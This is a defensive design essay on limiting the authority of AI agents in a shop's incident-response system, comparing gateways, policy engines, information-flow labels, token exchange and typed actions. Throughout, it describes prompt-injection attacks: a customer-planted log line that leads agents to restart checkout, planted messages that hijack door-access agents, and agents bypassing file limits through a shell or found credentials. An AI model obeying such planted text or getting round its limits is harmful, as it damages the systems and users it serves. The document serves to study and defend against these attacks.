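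        "type": "http",
        "url": READ_URL,
        "headers": {"Authorization": f"Bearer {READ_TOKEN}"},
    }},
    allowed_tools=[f"mcp__read__{name}" for name in READ_TOOLS],
    disallowed_tools=["Bash", "Read", "Grep", "Glob",
                      "Edit", "Write", "NotebookEdit", "Agent"],
    permission_mode="dontAsk",
    setting_sources=[],
)
```

The most important change is to the server. The tutorial runs all 12 tools on one local server. Here the investigation connects to a separate service whose code contains only the eight reading tools, using a token valid only for that service. The four missing tools are the file editor, the shell, the report writer and the runbook tool, which has a remediation phase as well as an investigation phase.

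The remaining lines configure the agent's own software. "disallowed_tools" hides built-in tools from the model. The list includes the file reader, because the tutorial keeps its API keys in a file in the working folder and reads there need no approval, and "Agent", so that the model can't start sub-agents. In "dontAsk" mode, the software refuses any call that would otherwise need a person's approval. Leaving "setting_sources" empty prevents a settings file in the project from approving more tools.

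The tutorial's log tool gets container logs through Docker, which by default doesn't distinguish between callers who may read and callers who may change things. The reading service should therefore read logs from a stored copy, or run where the agent can't reach it or its access to Docker. The remediation step would run as a separate program with a different token. Instead of the shell, it would have the checked editing tool and a fixed redeployment operation.

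#### One process and one set of keys

If the shop defines all five agents as sub-agents in one program and gives each the right tool list, the agents have separate conversations but run in the same process, as the same user, with the same files and environment variables. If those hold the tokens for both the log search and the rollback, code running in that process can use either one. An attacker might get code to run through a shell tool that someone added for convenience, or through a flaw in an ordinary tool. The tool lists wouldn't stop that code, because they only limit what a model can request.

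Li and colleagues observed the same weakness in their tests, where the file tool refused a write but the same write succeeded when the agent used the shell. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule against editing a folder applies to the file tools and to shell commands that the software recognises, but a script that opens files itself can still write there. Anthropic therefore recommends having the operating system enforce such limits.

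Keys in a shared environment can also add tools. In the tutorial, setting a PagerDuty key makes the tool server offer four more tools, including ones that create and close incidents. Lehrburger and He present this as a convenience, since it needs no code changes. However, someone who adds a key for one agent may also give the new tools to every other agent that uses the server.

The shop should therefore run at least the remediation agent in its own pod, with its own account and no shared files. Giving each of the three readers its own pod too would be better, because a fault in one would not expose the others' data. Anthropic's deployment guide also recommends keeping keys out of the agent's environment. A proxy outside the agent's container adds them to its requests, as the gateway does in the AWS tutorial. Code running inside the container can still make any request that the proxy allows.

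### A gateway that judges each call

A gateway is a separate program, so the log reader can't change the gateway's rules even if an attacker takes over the log reader's pod. When the restart request arrives with the log reader's token, the gateway refuses it because no rule allows it. This requires each agent to have its own token, which the agents in the AWS tutorial don't.

The gateway must also be the agent's only route to the network. Otherwise, an agent with a shell and a key could bypass it and contact Kubernetes directly. Anthropic describes a container with no network connection except a local socket that leads to the proxy. The proxy should allow few destinations, since the agent can send data to any of them.

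#### Permission to use a tool, and permission for a call

Many systems check only whether an agent may use a tool. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes this from checking each call with its actual arguments. Checking argument types isn't enough either. If a rollback tool takes a version number, a type check would reject "latest" but accept the number of an old release with a known security hole.

Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. By default, all three limit which tools or actions an agent can use, but none checks the values in each call against a policy. Developers can add such a check. In a demonstration with LangChain, a fixed tool call changed a merchant's simulated payout account to the attacker's. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic wrote, blocked the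 same call because the attacker's account wasn't on an approved list.

A small error in such a check can let a forbidden call through. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment only if it was larger than the maximum. The special value "not a number" never counts as larger than anything, so it passed. The corrected check requires an ordinary number within the range, and the shop's limit of 3 to 12 copies of checkout needs the same kind of check. After the fix, ScopeGate refused all 48 malformed or disguised calls in its test set, and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could read the reasons for each refusal and try again. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the checker and the tests, so these results are early evidence.

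#### Progent

A policy engine is a program that checks a proposed call against a set of rules and decides whether to allow it. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that security specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend refusing every tool call that no rule allows. They call this the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents and name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as engines that can do it.

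Progent is a policy engine built for agents. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, write its policies as lists of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on the arguments. A rule for the log reader could read roughly as follows:

```
allow search_logs
  when service = "checkout" and minutes <= 60 and lines <= 500
```

For each call, Progent checks the rules for that tool, starting with the "forbid" rules. It blocks the call if a "forbid" rule matches; otherwise, it allows the call if an "allow" rule matches. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call and by default returns a message with the reason, so that the agent can try another way to do its task. Progent blocks the log reader's restart this way because no rule covers a restart tool. No model is involved in the decision, so the same call under the same policy always gets the same answer.

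Writing a policy for every possible task would take too long for a general assistant, so Progent has a language model draft one from the user's request. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more, and this is a weak point, because what the agent learns may include planted text. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. Let A(P) be the set of calls that a policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

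A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that every call allowed by the new policy was already allowed by the old one. A solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that P′ allows and P doesn't. If there is none, the change only narrows the agent's permissions. If there is one, the change is an expansion and needs approval. Reducing the log reader's limit from 60 minutes to 30 would take effect at once. Adding a restart tool would not, however convincing the log line that prompted it.

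Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks with planted instructions, using GPT-4o as the agent. On AgentDojo, which covers office work, banking and travel, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. A simpler defence that removed whole tools without checking arguments stopped fewer attacks and blocked more legitimate work.

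Some newer models resist planted text better than GPT-4o. The AgentDojo attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 without Progent and 0.5% of the time with it.

In the main tests, Progent approved every proposed expansion automatically. Shi and colleagues did this to represent a careless user, so refused expansions did not contribute to the low attack success rates. Most of the reduction came from the first policy, which cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% with updates turned off. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer had few to check.

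*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which assesses an earlier version of Progent, warns that text planted in tool results could cause an update that loosens the policy. The comparison step answers this objection only if someone reviews the expansions. The paper also notes that the guarantees depend on the policies, which people can get wrong.

In the ScopeGate paper, Mellafe Zuvic argues that no part of a policy should come from a model's output at any stage, because text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the rule. Progent lets a model write the first policy because Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest. That assumption is doubtful in the shop, where the log reader gets its task from a coordinator that may already have read findings based on customers' text. The shop also has less need for automatic rules, since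 its five agents do much the same jobs in every incident. Engineers can write the rules once and review them like code. Progent supports fixed policies of this kind, and model-written rules cannot override them.

Progent can hold a separate policy for each sub-agent, which is what the shop needs, but its multi-agent experiment didn't test that option. Shi and colleagues built a coordinator with six specialists and applied one policy to the whole group, because all of the agents worked for the same user. At the shop, a shared policy that allowed the remediation agent to perform a restart would also allow the log reader to do so.

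A developer can build Progent into the agent's software or run it as a proxy. The proxy needs no changes to the agent, but it misses built-in tools that don't use MCP. The built-in version can cover those tools, but it runs inside the process it is supposed to control.

Neither version checks what an agent writes in its reports, so a misled log reader could still recommend a restart to the coordinator. Progent also can't stop a harmful choice that its rules permit.

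### The credential at the API

If the restart request reaches Kubernetes with the log reader's token, Kubernetes refuses it because no rule lets that account patch a deployment. It does this whether the request came from a tool, a shell or an attacker's program. This protection still works if an attacker controls everything in the log reader's pod and bypasses the gateway.

A limit tied to an agent's credential fails if the request carries a different credential. PocketOS's agent found one in a file. A gateway can cause the same problem if it uses one powerful account for every agent's calls, because an error in one gateway rule could then let the log reader restart checkout. The shop's gateway should hold a separate Kubernetes token for each agent that needs one and make each call with the calling agent's token. The restart would then go through only if there were mistakes in two places.

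Different people should control those two places. Neither the engineers who adjust prompts and tool lists nor the agents' software needs permission to edit Kubernetes roles. If one deployment pipeline can change the prompt, the gateway's rules and the roles, a single bad commit can remove all the protections.

The Kubernetes role is enough to prevent the log reader from carrying out the restart. The remediation agent's role can't allow a restart without also allowing a change to the program being run, so the gateway has to distinguish between the two.

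## Passing work between agents without passing authority

The log reader doesn't have permission to restart checkout, but its reports can lead to a restart. It writes a summary, the coordinator turns the summary into a request, and the remediation agent, which has the permission, carries out the request. Limits on each agent's calls don't prevent this, because only text passes from one agent to the next.

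Suppose the shop's payment provider slows down. Checkout's workers wait for replies, and the log reader finds hundreds of lines about blocked workers. It reports that checkout is stuck and that a restart should clear it. A person who saw only those lines might make the same mistake. The restart interrupts customers who are paying and doesn't fix the slow provider.

Suppose the provider is working normally. A customer submits a run of malformed addresses, which raises the error rate until an alert fires. One address is written like an engineer's note, stating that blocked workers are a known fault and that restarting checkout is the runbook fix. If the log reader obeys disguised text as readily as several models did in LogJack, it reports a restart as the documented fix, and the customer can repeat this at any time.

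The same checks run in both cases, and none of them stops the restart:

| Step | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The log reader searches the logs | The gateway compares the service, time range and number of lines with the rule | Pass |
| The search tool fetches the lines | Kubernetes looks up the log reader's role | Pass |
| The log reader reports to the coordinator | None, since reporting is its job | – |
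| The coordinator asks for a restart | None, since handing out work is its job | – |
| The remediation agent calls the restart tool | The gateway finds a rule that allows this agent to restart checkout | Pass |
| The tool patches the deployment | Kubernetes finds the permission, and the admission policy finds the image unchanged | Pass |

The remediation agent is a confused deputy. It uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of the log reader in one case and a customer in the other, neither of whom is allowed to restart checkout. Surapani and colleagues suggest tracking who gave authority to whom separately from where content came from and went. Here the authority behind the restart is valid, but the path of the content is at fault. In the second case, that path runs from an address field to a change in production.

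Some published designs let one agent's errors pass into another agent's prompt. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) describes a pipeline that pastes the diagnosis agent's answer into the prompt of the agent that plans the repair. The pipeline produces a brief for people to read, so a bad diagnosis does less harm there than it would in a system that carries out repairs automatically.

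### Fixed fields in place of free text

The log reader could fill in a form instead of writing a summary:

```json
{
  "fault": "workers_blocked",
  "first_seen": "14:02",
  "matching_lines": 212,
  "search_id": "logs-7"
}
```

The model chooses only the fault, from a list of six, and the search tool fills in the other fields. A planted line can still influence which fault the model picks, but the form has no field for a remedy or a version number.

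In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) calculate how much influence such a form leaves to an attacker. Their runtime for groups of agents can hand an untrusted web page to a fresh sub-agent that has no project files and no network access. The sub-agent answers one question with yes, no or unclear, and the software treats any other reply as unclear. One of three words carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, which limits the page's influence on the agent that acts to that amount, provided the timing of the reply reveals nothing extra. The shop's list of six faults allows about 2.6 bits per report. Eisenach and colleagues point out that the sub-agent's answer can still be wrong.

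The form helps more against planted text than against bad judgment. In the honest mistake, the log reader correctly reports blocked workers, and the coordinator has to weigh that against the other findings but may still choose a restart. In the attack, the customer can no longer suggest a restart directly.

A single open field can undo much of the benefit. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on CaMeL, a system in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and another only processes text. A homeowner asked it to grant door access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. The attacker had planted a message containing their own ID, so CaMeL followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access. In the shop, the equivalent field is the version to roll back to, so its value should come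 from the change-history reader.

Structured output also isn't enough if a model fills in the action. *Semantic Observability for Autonomous Systems Diagnostics* (2026) has a diagnosis agent write its report, including the proposed fix, in a fixed format. An engineer's approval or an automated trial on a small part of the system comes before the rollback, and that step provides most of the protection. A summary by another model, such as AOI's Compressor, is still free text.

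### Evidence from another source

The remediation agent could check the evidence itself before it acts. It isn't allowed to read the logs, but with the optional tenth permission, to query metrics, it could see that checkout's memory use is flat and that requests to the payment provider are slow, which is a good reason not to restart.

But the agent still has the restart request in its context, and it may go ahead despite the flat memory use. A stricter version puts the check in the restart tool, as ordinary code that blocks the restart unless memory use has risen past a set level in the last hour. This blocks the restart in both cases and allows it in the leaking-cache incident. It also blocks some restarts that would have helped, and an engineer then has to perform them. An attacker who can send enough traffic may also be able to raise memory use enough to pass the check.

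### Labels that follow the text

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and applies rules to those labels wherever the data goes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary access control, which allows or denies access at one point. In the shop, the software around the models would mark every log search result as untrusted. Anything the log reader wrote after reading a result would also be marked untrusted, as would the coordinator's request.

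*A2AS* (2025) describes an attack much like the shop's, in which text in a log file leads one agent to forward harmful instructions to agents that carry out recovery. Two of its proposed controls are tags around the log content and instructions to treat logs only as data. Both depend on the model following them, unlike labels that the surrounding software keeps.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) uses a strict rule that permits consequential tool calls only from a context with no untrusted content. This rule stops both restarts, but it also stops the rollback in the leaking-cache incident, because by then the coordinator has read the log reader's report. An agent's label can quickly become too restrictive in this way, according to the paper. Incident-response systems are especially prone to this problem because their evidence is mostly text that someone else produced.

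The shop has three ways to loosen the rule:

- It can let the log reader's form reach the coordinator without the mark, accepting 2.6 bits of possible influence per report.
- It can change the order of work. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets a sub-agent use tools and restricts them only after it has read untrusted data. The shop's coordinator could likewise consult metrics and release history first, and request a rollback before it opens the log reader's report.
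- It can refuse only those changes that rest entirely on untrusted content. A request for a rollback would have to include the number of a stored finding from the metrics reader or the change-history reader. The gateway would look up the finding itself, because a coordinator that has read planted text might misdescribe it.

With the third rule, the gateway would refuse a restart that only the log reader's report supports. The honest mistake could still get through if the coordinator attached an irrelevant metric, such as slow response times. So the gateway needs a list of which findings support which changes, which makes the rule similar to the memory test in the restart tool. Some real faults appear only in the logs, such as an unusual character that crashes checkout, and a person would need to approve fixes for those.

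Automatic labeling is another weak point. *SafeFlow* (2026) traces untrusted content across agents from its source to the final action and applies fixed rules to that path. But models supply some of the labels and reconstruct part of the context, so the same workflow can produce different decisions on different runs. The shop can avoid this for logs because every log search result gets the same label.

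### SEAgent

SEAgent, which Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, applies information-flow rules to several agents at once. They define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request. Messages to other agents count as actions, so the log reader's recommendation could be an escalation even though the log reader calls no forbidden tool. Nobody knows the minimum set of actions in advance for a real request, so SEAgent relies on rules about suspicious paths.

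While the agents work, SEAgent builds a graph. Its nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and an arrow shows information passing from one to another. People label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy and whether that output is private. Agents and databases get similar labels for trustworthiness. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules and allows the call, blocks it or asks the user. A rule for the shop, adapted from one of theirs, could read:

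```
Goal deny
Path tool:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND B.action=="WRITE"
     AND B.sensitivity!="LOW"
```

This blocks a sensitive write if information from an untrusted tool has reached it through any agents in between. The shop's path runs from log search through the log reader, coordinator and remediation agent to the restart tool.

Ji and colleagues demonstrate the multi-agent problem with a smart home. A user installs a web-search agent from an outside source, and its hidden instructions tell it to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent can't unlock the door, but it broadcasts the request, and the trusted smart-lock agent complies. The same attack worked when the search agent was benign and the instruction came from a web page. SEAgent's rule against confused deputies blocks sensitive tool calls that trace back to an unverified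 agent. That rule wouldn't protect the shop, whose log reader is its own software and would count as trusted, so the shop needs the rule about untrusted tools.

In single-agent tests on AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. On InjecAgent, attacks using text planted in a database succeeded 50% to 80% of the time against an undefended agent, depending on the type of harm, and never against SEAgent. A model drafted the labels and people corrected them, so the zero success rates depend on careful labeling. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent wrongly blocked two, or 5.13% of those that used three or more tools. In both, the agent read Wikipedia and then created a medical record or an appointment. The shop's agents also read outside sources before making changes.

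There is much less evidence on systems with several agents. The smart-lock defence is a case study, because the researchers found no large benchmark for such attacks. They also ran travel tasks with nine agents and mortgage tasks with five. SEAgent completed 74.24% of the travel tasks and 63.11% of the mortgage tasks, against 71.97% and 52.46% for a plain system. But the tools were simulated, so the researchers switched off the labels and rule enforcement in those runs. The figures therefore measure the rest of SEAgent, including its memory system, and don't show how often its rules would block legitimate work between agents.

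The shop would need to review two of SEAgent's defaults. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, whereas Progent blocks it. SEAgent's original rule on untrusted tools also applies only to tools labeled as external. Someone could reasonably label the shop's log search as local, because the logs are in the shop's own system, and the rule would then not cover text in the logs that customers typed.

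### The coordinator's authority

The shop gives the coordinator no permissions, but many delegation schemes assume that an agent passes on part of its own permissions. Under such a scheme, a coordinator needs every permission that any of its sub-agents might need. The shop's coordinator would hold all nine permissions and also read every report, which amounts to running everything under one account.

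Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives a precise rule for narrowing. A scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, the permitted actions A, the permitted classes of data D, and the forbidden combinations of actions X. Software outside the model combines the parent's scope with the child's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A child keeps only the resources, actions and data that both its own scope and its parent's permit, and it inherits every prohibition, so it can never have more authority than its parent. However, if the shop applied this rule with its coordinator as the parent, the coordinator would have no permitted actions, and so the remediation agent would have none either.

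The chain of authority therefore has to begin outside the coordinator. An engineer can write one grant for checkout incidents that covers the nine permissions, and the ordinary software that starts the agents can hold it. The remediation agent then gets only the permissions included in both that grant and its own role. The coordinator may ask for a rollback, but the authority to perform one never passes through it. *AgentCap* (2026) usefully adds an explicit list of which types of agent may delegate to which others. The shop's list would let the coordinator, but not the log reader, send work to the remediation agent.

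Narrowing limits what a hijacked agent can do, but it wouldn't prevent either restart, because the remediation agent needs that permission for its job. Muruaga explicitly excludes poor choices within an agent's scope. The forbidden combinations help against some attacks, such as reading confidential files and then sending a message outside. When Muruaga inserted attack calls directly into AgentDojo runs, the combinations cut the rate of data theft from 75–100% to zero, but task completion also fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting. But a ban on "read logs, then restart" would block good restarts as well as bad ones.

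### Exchanging a token for a narrower one

The standard way to narrow a credential is an exchange, which Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify. OAuth is the common standard for giving one program limited access to another. In the shop, a rollback could go like this:

1. The coordinator asks for a rollback of checkout.
2. The software that starts the agents sends two tokens to a token service. One represents the party on whose behalf the work happens, and the other identifies the remediation agent.
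3. It names the service where the new token will be used and asks for the rollback permission only.
4. The token service checks both tokens and its own policy, then issues a new token that lasts a few minutes.
5. The rollback tool accepts that token, while the log system and other services reject it.

The new token can keep both identities. Simplified, it might contain:

```json
{
  "sub": "oncall-engineer",
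  "act": {
    "sub": "remediation-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  },
  "aud": "checkout-changes",
  "scope": "rollback"
}
```

In the token, "sub" identifies the person the agents work for, "act" identifies the agent acting now and contains the agent before it, and "aud" identifies the service that should accept it. Jones and colleagues call this delegation and distinguish it from impersonation, in which the receiving service can't tell the agent from the person. Kiro's use of the AWS employee's role worked like impersonation. Michael Scott, security chief of the software company Immuta, describes the practical problem in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*: if a log shows only that a service account read sensitive data, investigators can't tell from it who authorized the access or why.

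The shop's incidents often start with an alert rather than a person's request. The token is more accurate if it names the alerting service, and names a person only after that person has approved something. Naming the engineer on call would record a decision the engineer didn't make.

The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard doesn't require the new token to be narrower than the original. That depends on the token service's policy, so a badly configured service could issue a broader one. Cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens issued from it, which is a good reason for short lifetimes. Muruaga points out that recording a chain of agents is different from reducing their authority at each step. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in a draft standard, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, that there are no common rules for preserving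 or validating the chain across several exchanges. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that services lack a shared vocabulary for comparing scopes from different steps, so they can't mechanically reject a step that widens them.

### Grants that can shrink but not grow

Some tokens let the holder narrow them without contacting the issuer. Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026), in *CAPMAS*, use macaroons, a type of token designed in 2014. Each restriction goes into a chain of codes computed with HMAC, a function that combines a secret with some text:

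```
sig0 = HMAC(root secret, "incident = 4127")
sig1 = HMAC(sig0, "service = checkout")
sig2 = HMAC(sig1, "operation = read")
```

An agent with the last code can add another restriction but can't remove "operation = read", because it would need the code from before that restriction was added, and nobody can run HMAC backwards to get it. The issuer checks the token by recomputing the chain from the root secret.

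In Veski and colleagues' tests, narrowing a macaroon was about 30 times faster than an OAuth exchange and halved the delay from delegation. The speed matters little to the shop, which makes only a few hand-offs per incident, each of which waits for a model to respond. A macaroon also relies on its holder to narrow it, so a coordinator could pass on its token unchanged. CAPMAS chooses the starting permissions by matching the user's request against a list, and it found exactly the right set in over 90% of tests. The shop's fixed scopes avoid the matching errors that occurred in the other tests.

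The L3M runtime refuses to start a sub-agent whose requested grant exceeds its parent's, instead of trimming the request. An agent may issue grants to its children but never to itself, and it can't write to the record that stores its own grant. Eisenach and colleagues used the Lean proof language to prove that the checks in the running code have these properties. If planted text convinced the shop's coordinator that it needed permission to restart checkout, the coordinator could not obtain that permission.

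That rule creates the same difficulty for the shop as Muruaga's formula. If the coordinator starts the remediation agent as its child, the coordinator needs the restart permission itself. L3M also supports peers that have separate grants and communicate only by messages, and the shop should use this arrangement. Each grant lists which agents its holder may write to, so the log reader could be allowed to write to the coordinator but not directly to the remediation agent.

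The proven bound on the whole tree doesn't cover what happens after a person widens a grant, so an engineer who hastily adds a permission during an outage can undo the bound. Eisenach and colleagues also assume that a hijacked agent will do anything its grant allows. Restrictions can make agents less effective. In L3M's tests, agents' success rate on 37 command-line tasks fell from 41.7% to 27.0% without a shell, though the tests didn't cover delegation between agents.

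### What is available now

Some products support token exchange. In April, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) that developers can swap a user's token for a narrower one that carries both the user's identity and the agent's. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* describes the same approach, adding an "act" entry for each agent in a chain.

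Uber has built its own version for work similar to the shop's. According to InfoQ (2026), an on-call engineer can ask one agent to investigate an issue, and that agent can pass the work to an investigation agent, which calls an internal tool through a gateway. Each agent gets a new token that works only for the next step and is valid for minutes. The token that reaches the gateway lists the engineer and every agent involved.

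Instead of storing a separate token for each agent, the shop's gateway could use Kubernetes impersonation to act as each agent's account. The older impersonation permission is all or nothing. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* describes a constrained form, in beta and on by default in version 1.36, that limits an impersonator to particular actions on particular resources. The gateway could act as the log reader only to read pods and their logs, and as the remediation agent only to patch the checkout deployment.

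| Part of the design | Available now | Research or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with fixed fields | Ordinary code in any system | – |
| Exchange for a narrower token | AWS and other products that follow the OAuth standard | – |
| Record of requester and acting agent | AWS, Ping Identity, and Uber for its own use | Common rules for validating a long chain |
| Constrained impersonation | Beta feature in Kubernetes | – |
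| Tokens that the holder can narrow | Macaroons as a general technique | CAPMAS and AgentCap for agents |
| Grants that agents can't widen | – | L3M, released as open source |
| Labels that follow content between agents | – | SEAgent and SafeFlow |

The products control agents' authority much better than they check content. Surapani and colleagues found that the major cloud platforms can limit which kinds of tool an agent uses but don't check whether a call is safe given what the agent has already read. The shop can buy the token service, but it has to write its own code to compare a restart request with the metrics.

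## Restricting restarts and other changes to production

A cluster command line is the simplest way to let the remediation agent restart checkout, scale it or roll it back, but a small mistake in a command can affect other services. For example, if the agent leaves the deployment's name out of the standard Kubernetes restart command, the command restarts every deployment in the namespace.

A typed action lets an agent make a change through a fixed operation with checked parameters instead of a free-form command. The model picks the operation and fills in the parameters, and ordinary code makes the change. For example, the code rejects a restart request that doesn't name a target.

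### Seven actions

In *Rebooting Microreboot*, published in April 2026, Laurent Bindschaedler builds a recovery system on typed actions. Its agents can propose seven actions and nothing else:

| Action | What it does | Effect type | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Restarts a service | Restartable | Run it again |
| Drain | Moves traffic away from a service | Compensatable | Restore the traffic |
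| Restore traffic | Sends the traffic back | Reversible | Drain again |
| Circuit-break | Cuts off calls to an unstable dependency | Reversible | Reset to the default |
| Rate-limit | Caps the requests a service receives | Reversible | Remove the limit |
| Scale | Adds or removes copies | Reversible | Make the opposite change |
| Roll back configuration | Restores earlier settings | Compensatable | Put the replaced settings back |

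The effect type determines what the software does if a plan fails partway. The software can repeat a restartable action and undo a reversible one with a fixed opposite action. A compensatable action needs its own repair step in the plan, so a plan that includes a drain must also include a step to restore traffic. Irreversible changes, such as deleting a database table, are not on the list, and the software blocks them unless an operator authorises them separately.

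Restarting a restartable service can still cause harm, and Bindschaedler notes that an action can do damage before anyone reverses it. The shop classes a restart as needing compensation. A restart is easy to repeat, but repeating it doesn't bring back the payments that the first one cut off. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026) scored five typed actions from 0 to 1 for how easily an operator can undo them in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* Rolling back configuration scored 0.90, and restarting scored 0.10, the lowest of the five.

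The seven actions also don't include a rollback to an earlier release, the action most needed in the leaking-cache incident. A team can add an action by supplying its effect type, a way to undo or compensate for it, and the resources to lock while it runs. The shop should class a release rollback as compensatable, since the new release may have changed data.

The shop's rollback action should also require a specific version. "Return to the previous version" is ambiguous in Kubernetes, because after one rollback the previous version is the leaking release, so a second rollback would restore the leak. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a similar system with four typed actions, avoids this by taking the target from a record of recent changes.

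### One restart, check by check

Suppose the leaking release changed the database in a way that no earlier version can handle, so none is on the approved list. A restart is then the best relief available while engineers fix the leak. Twenty-four services call checkout. One of them, the cart service, is slow because it is waiting for checkout, so the remediation agent proposes restarting both.

The proposal goes to a small trusted program, which Bindschaedler calls the actuation microkernel. Only this program can change the cluster. It holds the broad Kubernetes permission that a restart requires, and the model can request only the restart.

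The program compares the proposal with a restart group, the set of services that the incident could justify restarting. Fixed code computes the group from traces, the records of requests passing between services:

1. It maps which services called which others during the incident.
2. It starts at the failing service and follows the calls to everything that service depends on.
3. It treats services that call each other in a loop as one unit.
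4. It orders the units so that a service restarts before the services that call it.
5. It marks every service with more than 20 callers for draining, and caps the group at 30 services.

Checkout calls the inventory and payment services, so its group has three members. The cart service is outside the group because it calls checkout but checkout doesn't call it. The program refuses the proposal with a short, structured explanation that the cart service is out of scope. The agent removes the cart service and tries again. The shop's permissions are narrower than the group, since the remediation agent may restart only checkout. If checkout needed to restart together with another service, an engineer would have to do it.

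Checkout has more than 20 callers, so the restart needs a drain first. In Bindschaedler's system the planning agent writes the drain into its plan. The shop's remediation agent has no permission to drain a service, so the trusted program should add the steps itself, which also means that the model can't forget them. Simplified, the plan is:

```json
{
  "actions": [
    {"type": "Drain", "service": "shop/checkout"},
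    {"type": "Restart", "service": "shop/checkout"},
    {"type": "RestoreTraffic", "service": "shop/checkout"}
  ],
  "locks": ["shop/checkout"],
  "preconditions": ["no rollout in progress"],
  "on_failure": "Compensate"
}
```

| Check | Question | Answer for this plan |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | May this agent restart this service? | Yes |
| Scope | Is the service in the restart group? | Yes |
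| Effect | Does every step have a way to recover? | Yes, and none is irreversible |
| Conflict | Has another plan locked checkout? | No |
| Rate | Has checkout had too many recent changes? | No, this is the first |
| Preconditions | Is the plan's assumption still true now? | Yes, no rollout has started |

The program then records the plan in a log so that it can finish or reverse the work if it crashes halfway. The shop should replace checkout's eight pods two at a time, so that the other pods can take new orders during the drain. Each pair stops receiving new orders, gets up to a minute to finish payments in progress, and is then replaced.

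Each step takes effect immediately and customers may notice it, unlike in a database transaction, where nobody sees the intermediate states. If the restart fails, the program restores traffic. If that fails too, it alerts a person and doesn't try further repairs.

### Harm with and without typed actions

Bindschaedler compared three arrangements, all using GPT-4. The first gave the agent raw tools, including the Kubernetes command line and a shell. The second allowed only the seven actions, which the trusted program checked. The third added an agent that reviewed each plan. The online tests injected faults into Social Network, a demonstration application with ten services. An action counted as harmful if response times or error rates then worsened by more than 10% for over 30 seconds.

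| Arrangement | Harm in simulation (100 incidents each) | Harm online | 95% interval for the online rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tools | 77% | 27 of 30 runs (90%) | 74–98% |
| Typed actions | 24% | 0 of 30 | 0–12% |
| Typed actions and a reviewing agent | 4% | 0 of 50 | 0–7% |

Ten more runs with a reviewing agent on a hotel-booking application also caused no harm, but ten harmless runs are compatible with a true rate of harm as high as 31%.

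The online difference is far too large to be chance, but it is less clear how well it carries over to a large company. In production traces from Alibaba, restarting one service affected a median of 8 others and at most 177, and Social Network has too few services to reproduce the bad cases. In the simulation, which used service maps from those traces and assumed the worst about how damage spreads, typed actions alone still did harm in about a quarter of incidents. The simulated rates depend on a harm model that Bindschaedler calibrated, so they are better evidence that permitted actions can do harm than of how often they do. The definition of harm is also lenient for a shop, because a 20-second checkout outage wouldn't count.

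The online tests don't show how much of the benefit comes from the short list of actions and how much from the checks. Cai and colleagues separated the two effects in 500 trials covering five kinds of fault. When a model ran its own repairs directly, 25.6% of previously healthy services got worse. Typed actions alone reduced this to 14.2%. Simulating each action and sending risky ones to a person reduced it further to 5.2%, but added about eight seconds per action and required a person's attention for 35% of actions. These results come from one benchmark and one older model, but in Bindschaedler's simulation, too, typing alone prevented only part of the harm.

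The safer design also added delay. The models in Bindschaedler's system spent about 13 seconds on diagnosis, planning and review, while the trusted program took a tenth of a second. For services that Kubernetes restarts quickly, recovery took about 23 seconds with the agents and 10 without them. For services that receive outside traffic, where Kubernetes is slow to detect faults, recovery times were almost equal, at 73 and 75 seconds. The shop should therefore let Kubernetes handle ordinary crashes. In the leaking-cache incident, the pods may stall without crashing, and 13 seconds matters little in an investigation that takes minutes.

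### When a permitted restart is wrong

Bindschaedler assumes that agents make mistakes but aren't malicious, and explicitly excludes prompt injection and false telemetry. If a customer plants a log line that leads the remediation agent to request a restart of checkout, the request passes every check in the table above.

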